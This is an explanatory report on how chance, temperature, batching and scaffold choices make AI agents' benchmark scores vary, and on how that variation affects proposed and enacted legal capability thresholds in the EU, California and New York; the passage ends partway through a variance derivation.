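# How chance and test set-up change AI agents' scores, and what that means for legal thresholds

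## What is an agentic score, and what goes into it?

An agentic score is the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that an AI system completes while working alone over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The tasks and the method of grading them make up a benchmark. Developers publish agentic scores when they release new models, and some laws and proposals would use such measured abilities to decide which models are subject to extra legal duties.

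Such a system is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so it needs surrounding software, called a scaffold (or, by many writers, a harness), to supply its instructions, carry out its commands and return the results. A model and a scaffold together make an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as this pair, and so does *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, instead describes agents by their behaviour, as systems that use tools, run in a loop and work out for themselves how to reach a goal. The definitions are compatible, but the pair definition creates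 a difficulty for lawmakers because a legal duty would fall on a model, while the score measures a model and a scaffold together.

### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each requiring an agent to repair a real fault in open-source software. The best models now solve more than 80% of the tasks, so the benchmark no longer separates them well, but its tasks are public and easy to follow. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, describes one involving Django, a framework for building websites. In September 2019 someone reported that the username box on Django's login form had lost its "maxlength" attribute, which stops a browser from accepting more than a given number of characters. The report is a few lines long and is the only description of the fault that the agent receives.

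The scaffold starts a container (a sealed-off computing environment) holding Django's code from before the repair. It then builds the opening text from general instructions (the system prompt) followed by the task prompt, which includes the fault report. The set-up copies mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source scaffold whose core loop is about 100 lines long (Gulati 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). The loop sends the text so far to the model, picks the command out of the model's answer, runs it, adds the output to the text and repeats.

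The model has one tool here, a command line, and each command may run for 60 seconds by default. In a made-up example, the model's first answer contains a command that searches the code for the login form, and the container returns a file name and a line number. The next command prints that part of the file, which sets a maximum length on the form field but never passes it to the web page. A third command edits the file, and a fourth runs Django's own tests. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the model's next input, and the model can try again. An attempt ends when the model prints an agreed completion signal along with its patch, the list of changed lines. If that never happens, the scaffold stops the attempt after 250 steps.

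An automatic check then runs 79 tests on the patch. Two that failed before the repair must now pass, and 77 that already passed must still pass. The patch counts as a success only if it passes all 79, with no partial credit. It need not match the official repair, which adds a net two lines to one file. But the tests can reject a patch over a difference that no visitor to the website would notice. One test compares the attribute with the number 254, so a patch that stored "254" as text would fail even though it produced the same web page.

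### From single tasks to a percentage

In one run, an agent attempts every task in the benchmark once. The run's score is the percentage of tasks solved, which SWE-bench reports as "% Resolved". With 500 tasks, each one is worth 0.2 percentage points ("points" below). EvalScope's page describes a shortened version with 50 tasks, where each is worth 2 points. A three-point gap between two agents is a difference of 15 tasks on the full benchmark and one or two on the short one.

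Testers would like to know an agent's pass@1, the average chance that it solves a task in one attempt. The score from a single run is a rough estimate of this. To get a better estimate, testers run the agent on every task several times, work out the fraction of successes for each task and average those fractions. Bjarnason and colleagues show that the result equals the average of the separate runs' scores. They also complain that many papers report pass@1 from a single run, and that few state how many runs they used.

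Two other measures use repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%. Someone concerned about a harmful act that needs to work only once would look at pass@k, while a firm that wants dependable customer service would look at pass^k. A legal text that refers only to a model's "score" doesn't specify which measure to use.

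Chance affects some tasks more than others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the testing organisation METR, describes repeated attempts by an agent built on the model GPT-5 at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at about a third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

### Chance, set-up and the choice of tasks

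Two scores for the same model can differ because of chance, a change in the set-up, or a different selection of tasks. Distinguishing these causes matters because they call for different remedies.

Run-to-run variance is the chance difference between scores from repeated runs in which nobody deliberately changed anything. A model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation. One reason, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is that providers process requests in batches, which can still change the output.

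A small invented example shows how to measure this. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks and an agent that always solves 52 of them, never solves 32, and has an even chance on the other 16. Its pass@1 is 60%. Five runs give 61, 57, 62, 59 and 61, which average 60. The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from the average:

- The differences from 60 are 1, −3, 2, −1 and 1.
- Their squares add up to 16.
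- Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 4, and the square root of 4 is 2.

So the standard deviation is 2 points. All of that spread comes from the 16 uncertain tasks, since the other 84 give the same result every time.

A confidence interval uses the spread between runs to show how precisely they estimate the average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines a 95% interval as one produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Here, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs is about 0.9 points. Multiplying that by 2.78, the usual factor for five runs, gives a margin of 2.5 points on either side of the average, so the interval is 57.5% to 62.5%. More runs would narrow it.

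Repeating runs does not reduce set-up variance, which is the differences between scores that appear when someone changes the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the computing limits or the testing effort. The stopping rule is a simple example. EvalScope allows 250 steps by default. The documentation of CooperBench, another benchmark that can use mini-SWE-agent, lists defaults of 100 steps and one dollar of model use. An agent that needs 120 steps to finish a task can succeed under the 250-step limit but will fail under the 100-step limit, however often the tester repeats the run.

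Many set-ups also fix a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write while it attempts a task (a token is a word or part of a word). A budget that is too small can make a capable model look weak. Avoiding this is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example through better prompts, more suitable tools, larger budgets or extra training. METR, for instance, first tries a new model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, within a limit on tokens and time, and then checks whether the token budget was sufficient. Using separate sets matters because a prompt adjusted on the same tasks that produce the final score may suit those tasks and few others.

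Not everyone separates chance from set-up in the same way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, counts prompt formatting as a further source of the noise that comes from a model's varying answers. For a legal test, it is more useful to count formatting as set-up, because a person chose the prompt and an authority could prescribe it or require its disclosure, whereas chance can only be reduced by averaging. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when the company hosting a model changes how it runs the model without telling anyone. The tester has altered nothing and will see what looks like chance.

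The choice of tasks is the remaining source of variation. A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its makers could have written, and another sample would have been somewhat easier or harder. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions drawn from a pool of which a model answers half correctly. Even if the model always answers a given question the same way, the number of correct answers varies from one set of questions to another, with a standard deviation of 5.

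In the example of the 100 tasks, the choice of tasks affects the score more than chance does. For one run on a fresh random selection of tasks, the score's variance (its standard deviation squared) is 24, the sum of 4 from chance and 20 from the choice of tasks. Averaging five runs reduces the variance from chance to 0.8 but does not change the variance from the choice of tasks. The 95% interval for the agent's ability on tasks of this kind is then about 51% to 69%, far wider than the interval for these particular 100 tasks.

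The right interval depends on what the score is meant to show. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The narrower interval applies if a rule sets a threshold of "60% on this benchmark", and the wider one applies if the rule concerns an ability and uses the benchmark as evidence of it. Comparing two models on the same tasks would remove some of the uncertainty, since tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. That reduction isn't available when a score is compared with a fixed cut-off, the value at which a measured capability would trigger a duty.

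### Where an agent's score can vary

In a question-and-answer test, a model answers each question and a grader compares the answer with the key. Chance, prompt wording and the choice of questions all affect the result. An agent test adds a scaffold, tools and a working computer, and the agent goes through the loop many times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) expresses the result of each attempt as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. The table applies this breakdown to the Django example and separates what can shift by accident from what somebody decides.

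| Part | In the Django task | What can shift by accident | What somebody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The fault report | How the model takes an unclear instruction | Which tasks to include and how to word them |
| Agent | The model and its scaffold | The model's random word choices, tool errors | Prompt, tools, step limit, token budget |
| Environment | The container with Django's code | Slow responses, unreliable outside services | Memory, time limits, internet access |
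| Scorer | The 79 tests | Little with fixed tests, more when another model does the grading | What counts as correct |

Mustahsan and colleagues also list the software that manages the test, which retries failed calls and enforces timeouts. Its settings can determine whether a brief network fault makes the agent fail a task.

The loop also lets small differences grow. In a question-and-answer test, an odd choice of words affects only one answer. In an agent test, each answer and each reply from the environment become part of the next input, so an early mistake can affect every later step. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, with no chance to fix a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 67% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 54%. Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, which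 reduces the effect.

A score can stay stable even when an agent's attempts can differ in many places. Two attempts at the Django task could search different files, run different commands and write different patches, yet both could pass all 79 tests. Jarmak describes a case in which scores on five tasks, graded by fixed tests, stayed close together over three repeats. Because those tests could give different attempts the same grade, the steady scores were evidence of stable scoring, but they did not show that the agent behaved the same way each time.

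## Which laws and proposals would act on such a score?

Under the EU AI Act, benchmark results can help decide which models carry extra duties, but the Act sets no threshold score for any benchmark. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act select developers by their training compute and revenue. Thresholds for measured ability appear in companies' own policies and in proposals. The most concrete proposal is in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service.

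| Rule | Cut-off | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-impact capabilities | No number; indicators and benchmarks count as evidence | Law |
| EU AI Act: training computation | More than 10^25 operations | Law |
| EU AI Act: designation by the Commission | Seven criteria, including benchmarks and autonomy, with no pass mark | Law |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Law, in force |
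| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Developers' autonomy thresholds | Mostly descriptions of research work that a model could take over | Company policy |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues' capability score | 0.99, as an illustration | Proposal |

### What the EU AI Act measures

The Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Every provider of such a model has basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this chapter on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according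 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Article 51 sets out which models are classified as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. Under paragraph 1(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in paragraph 1(a).

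Elsewhere the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Unlike a fixed benchmark score, this relative standard rises whenever a better model appears, even if nobody amends the law.

Under paragraph 2, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model trained with less computation can still have such capabilities. A provider can estimate the amount before training ends, and the figure doesn't depend on the prompt, the scaffold or luck in testing. But it is only an indirect measure of capability, which, as Hobbhahn and colleagues point out, also depends heavily on the quality of the training data.

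In practice the shortcut has become the main test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the whole high-impact route the "compute threshold condition". The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros at the time and that only a handful of companies did it. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi's earlier *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold and that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. The Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026.

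### Could the Commission add a benchmark cut-off?

The Commission could set a benchmark cut-off without a new law. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires it to change the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It would do this by delegated act, a binding measure adopted under powers granted in the original law. There is no sign that it has used this power to set a benchmark cut-off. The wording is a little odd, because it refers to "thresholds" in paragraphs 1 and 2 although paragraph 1 contains no number.

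The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change Article 51 or the designation criteria, and they kept the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts on both (Council of the EU, 2026). The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can also block an individual delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

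Technical standards could settle how to run a test, but they are further off. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

The missing number matters most to a provider whose model falls below the threshold of 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. A provider knows when the two weeks begin if its model passes the computation threshold, but otherwise it has to judge whether its model matches the most advanced ones, and the law does not specify the benchmarks, test set-up or margin for deciding that.

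### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can later request a reassessment. For a designation the Commission must take seven criteria into account, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces in full:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
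- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only one criterion in the annex includes a number. The law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so a model could do poorly on one and still be designated.

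An agentic score fits most directly under the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations. Under that criterion, the Commission is to consider how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its level of autonomy and scalability, and "the tools it has access to". Tools are part of the test set-up as much as of the model, and the annex does not specify which ones an assessment should include. Since the Commission weighs the criteria together, it could treat a noisy score as one piece of evidence among several, which a pass mark would not allow.

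### California and New York select developers, not scores

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

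Neither legal test uses benchmark scores, so a developer doesn't move in or out of the law's scope when an agent's score varies between runs.

In California, a company's own capability thresholds can have legal consequences. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company chooses the thresholds and the tests, but once it has published the framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company fails to follow it.

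New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes the same approach, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" need updating. A capability measure could enter the law this way, but the legislature would have to vote for it.

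### Autonomy thresholds in developers' frameworks

The large developers wrote such thresholds before any law required them. Most describe a job rather than a score. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its "High" level for self-improvement at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 included a level at which a model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

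No benchmark measures these things directly, so a company has to decide which scores would suggest that a model is getting close. Anthropic's policy included an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, the company set the cut-off for this checkpoint at solving more than half of 42 especially hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, averaged over ten runs. This cut-off applied to an agent's score and came with a stated number of runs, but it was an internal signal for closer study that the company could change at any time.

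The same checkpoint resembles a trigger based on a time horizon. A 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The checkpoint also used task length but did not itself give a success rate. None of the three laws mentions a time horizon.

In the EU, providers of models already classified as having systemic risk can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they meet their duties. Signatories sort their models into risk tiers. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal before the signatories that would have them forecast when a future model will exceed the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. Here too, capability affects what a provider must do after classification, not which models the law covers.

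### A proposed capability score for the EU

Hobbhahn and colleagues try to fill the gap in Article 51(1)(a) with a number. Their study, published in October 2025, is one of six from a pool of 15 outside experts. The editors state that it represents the authors' opinions, not the position of the Commission or the JRC. The study presents a way to identify high-impact capabilities but leaves open whether it is a suitable tool for the legal classification.

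They propose a basket of six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each;
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, short programming exercises;
- a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified;
- a "lite" version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

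The last two are agentic. The authors look for benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public and cheap to run, with about $1,000 and three days of one person's work as a guide. They exclude saturated benchmarks, meaning those on which the three best models score within one point of the maximum. They already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated.

To combine the results, they use principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many related measurements. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single weighted sum can capture much of the difference between models. The calculation has four steps:

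1. Collect the scores of many models on every benchmark. The worked example has 33 models.
2. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by a measure of the spread, so that all benchmarks are on a common scale.
3. Find the set of weights that makes the weighted sum vary as much as possible from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, which the authors interpret as general capability.
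4. Apply the same averages, spreads and weights to any new model.

In the worked example, the first component accounts for 69% of the variance between models, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. So almost a third of the variation lies outside the number that would decide a model's status. Rearranging the steps gives an equation that a provider can fill in. Here P, G, M and H stand for the scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

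Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Gaining one point on each of the four benchmarks raises the result by about 0.10. After adjusting for differences in spread, each benchmark carries between 23% and 26% of the weight. Because these weights are nearly equal, the paper also offers a simpler version, close to a plain average, which should lose very little.

### Where the 0.99 comes from

The equation ranks models but cannot determine where the legal line should be. To set that line, the authors use the score of a borderline reference model as the cut-off. Their example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scores 0.99. They stress that this number has no special meaning and that the choice of reference model is up to the enforcement authority.

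For example, GPT-4o scored 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, 47.6% on MATH-level-5 and 90.2% on HumanEval. Multiplying each score by its weight gives 1.91, 1.44, 1.09 and 1.79, which add up to 6.23. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The published 0.99 comes from weights with more decimal places, so anyone using the printed equation would find that GPT-4o falls just short of the cut-off that GPT-4o itself defines. A legal text would have to fix this discrepancy, which is easy to do.

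Nine of the 33 models score at or above 0.99. The next model, Mistral Large, scores 0.94, and an extra 1.6 points on GPQA-diamond alone would put it over the threshold. The choice of reference model has a much larger effect. By July 2025 the authors thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic than GPT-4o. An early version of o1 scores 2.79 in their table, and a cut-off at that score would cover only two of the 33 models.

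To avoid the expense of running the full basket on weaker models, the proposal also includes minimum scores, again as illustrations. A model that scores less than 65% on MMLU-Pro is tested no further. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimums are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass these go on to the remaining benchmarks, including the agentic ones. These minimums are also cut-offs, and GPT-4o clears the one for mathematics by just 2.6 points. A model that did badly on the written questions would never take an agentic test, however good an agent it was.

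DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model for its time, ranks 31st out of 33 in the table because of a faulty set-up in which it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Its score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have excluded it at the first step. The paper reports the fault and describes the table as a proof of concept, but under a real rule the same mistake would have exempted a capable model from the rule's duties.

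### The agentic part is the least specified

The worked example leaves out both agentic benchmarks, SWE-bench and MLE-bench. The equation has no weights for them, and finding those weights would require running a range of models on all six tests and repeating the analysis. If the simpler version weighted all six tests equally, each of the 50 SWE-bench tasks would move the combined average by a third of a point.

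The testing instructions are uneven in the same way. For the four question benchmarks, the paper fixes the prompt style, the temperature and the number of runs (one for MMLU-Pro, and an average of three for each of the others). For the agentic benchmarks, it gives no number of runs, token budget or step limit. It suggests a minimal scaffold with three tools, for typing commands, running Python code and editing files. The authority could supply a ready-made version in Inspect, an open-source testing framework.

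The argument for a minimal scaffold is that the method only has to show differences between models, not each model's best performance. This works if a better scaffold would help all models by about the same amount. If it would help some much more than others, the models' ranking depends on which scaffold the authority picks.

The paper also accepts that a provider who wanted a low score could get one more easily on an agentic test, by making a poor effort at elicitation. It says concern for reputation should discourage this, because customers read the same benchmarks. If the authority gets a substantially better result using the provider's stated methods, the authority's result would take precedence.

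### What the robustness tests checked

An annex to the study tests how much the ranking changes under three kinds of disturbance. It compares rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and falls as they order more pairs of models differently.

- **Removing benchmarks.** Leaving out any one of the four gives values between 0.91 and 0.93. Leaving out two gives 0.80 to 0.88.
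- **Removing models.** Values stay above 0.97 with 20 of the 33 models gone and fall to 0.81 with 30 gone.
- **Adding noise.** The authors add random numbers to the scores. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, tau is 0.97, which means that 9 of the 528 possible pairs of models swap places. At 5 points it is 0.91, or 23 pairs.

None of these tests repeats a measurement. The noise is simulated, and the authors chose its size. They consider it large, probably bigger than the effect of adding worked examples to a prompt. That may be true of written questions, but the annex contains no agentic scores. Kendall's tau also describes the whole ranking, while a legal rule depends on which models are above the cut-off. Swapping the two models on either side of the cut-off hardly changes tau, but it changes which company has extra duties.

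### Keeping the cut-off up to date

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the authority review the benchmarks, the cut-off, the list of models and the testing instructions every six months. It would drop saturated benchmarks and move the cut-off so that it still separates the most advanced models from the rest. A model could therefore lose its high-impact status without changing, because newer models had overtaken it.

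That schedule would be hard to meet with delegated acts. If the Commission set the cut-off in one, the Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object and could take six, so a new number might be due for replacement by the time it took effect. The Commission could revise the numbers faster if it published them in guidelines, but guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

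## How much does a score change between identical runs?

On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of roughly one to two points, and the best and worst of ten runs can be six points apart. On benchmarks of about 30 tasks, the standard deviation is often two to six points. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation, so testers have to reduce it with more runs or more tasks.

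### How identical runs come apart

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. The software running the model turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a customer-service agent is choosing its next action and each action counts as one token. The software divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result, and scales the resulting values so that they add up to 100%.

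| Next action | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At a temperature of 1, more than a third of runs would begin with something other than looking up the order.

Each chosen token becomes part of the model's input for the next one, so one different token changes the probabilities of everything that follows, including the agent's later commands.

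Bjarnason and colleagues recorded a case in which a small early difference between two runs decided the outcome. An agent built on the model Qwen3-32B had to make Django's Paginator, which splits long lists into pages, work in an ordinary Python loop. Both runs used a temperature of zero, and their first 93 tokens were the same. Then the model wrote that it would search for the Paginator class in one run, and that it would check the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it guessed which file to search and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the second, it searched a whole folder, read more of the code, found the right place and passed the tests.

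### Why temperature 0 does not make runs repeat

At temperature 0, the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. The text can still vary because the token scores differ slightly from run to run.

Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. An error this small changes which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost the same score. But an agent writes thousands of tokens, and one different token can be enough to make two runs take different actions.

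The order of addition changes mainly because of batching. A provider's server processes many users' requests together, and the size of each batch depends on demand. The chips split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Hydari and Iqbal credit this explanation to the company Thinking Machines Lab. Batching means that an agent's output can depend on how busy the server is.

The number format also affects how much runs differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on machines with two and four graphics chips. The probability of the model's top token varied at least four times as much in BF16 as in FP16, which keeps more digits.

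Engineers can remove the numerical differences, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, a small model gave the same output 1,000 times, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 60%. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. Some serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but a tester who uses a provider's ordinary service can't assume they are switched on.

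Even if the arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, differences in the environment could still change the score. A command with a 60-second limit will finish if it takes 59 seconds in one run but time out if it takes 61 in the next. Web pages and databases can also change between runs.

Even if a tester fixed every source of chance and got the same score each time, that score could still be unusually high or low for that agent. The agent's pass@1 is an average over many possible runs, and repeating one of them exactly adds no information about the others.

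*WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, compares two set-ups at temperature 0 that differ only in what happens after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should match. But the first attempt passed in one set-up and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) with the model M2.7, and on 104 of 820 (12.7%) with GLM-5.

### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between identical runs, using three openly available models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger programming model from the French company Mistral. They ran each model with two scaffolds. They wrote the first, nano-agent, themselves, so no developer could have used it in training. The second, R2E-Gym,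 has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model.

Each pair ran at the temperature that the model's developer recommends and again at zero, giving 12 configurations. Each configuration ran ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average score in per cent, followed by the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
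|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a developer who ran that agent once could have published either number. These gaps are larger than the standard deviations because they compare extremes. When scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten runs are typically about three standard deviations apart. The scores were consistent with a bell curve in 11 of the 12 configurations. In a separate project cited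 in the paper, experiments on the same benchmark had a median standard deviation of 1.2 points.

At temperature 0, the standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and it was never lower than at the recommended temperature. The table is strong evidence that scores still vary between runs at temperature 0. Evidence that temperature 0 adds noise is weak, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of about a quarter either way.

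Temperature 0 did lower DeepSWE-preview's average, by 11 points with nano-agent and by 15 with R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's average hardly moved. An authority that prescribed temperature 0 to get repeatable results would therefore keep the noise and take away at least a third of one model's score. (The gap of almost 29 points between Devstral-2's two scaffolds is set-up variance, not chance.)

Runs with the same set-up soon began to differ. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was the fifth at the recommended temperature, about 0.5% of the way through the attempt, and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the ninth at the recommended temperature and the 32nd at temperature 0. The researchers expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, but they did not test this by varying task length.

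### One success in five attempts, or five in five

The ten runs also show how much depends on the number of attempts that count. Suppose a tester makes m attempts at each task and c of them succeed. The estimates of pass@k and pass^k are then averages over all tasks of these two quantities:

pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The first formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share in which all k succeed. If an agent solves a task in two of ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success. When scores are averaged across tasks, this task therefore counts as 78% for pass@5 and 0% for pass^5.

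DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five, so on 37% of tasks some attempts succeeded and others failed. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was steadier. It solved 63.5% of tasks on one attempt, 76.2% at least once in five and 49.1% in all five. The largest gap between the score for one attempt and the score for at least one success in five was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

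DeepSWE-preview would reach a legal cut-off of 50% if the rule counted a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeded. Its average score per attempt is more than 15 points below that cut-off. The choice between these two scoring rules changes the result much more than run-to-run noise does.

### Working out the noise from the tasks

A tester can calculate the noise in a score from the results on individual tasks. Let p be the chance that the agent solves a particular task in one attempt. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). The variance is zero for a task the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for a task it solves half the time.

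The score is the sum of the results divided by the number of tasks, N. If luck on one task is independent of luck on the others, the variances add up. Dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N², so:

Variance of the score on fixed tasks = (sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks) / N²

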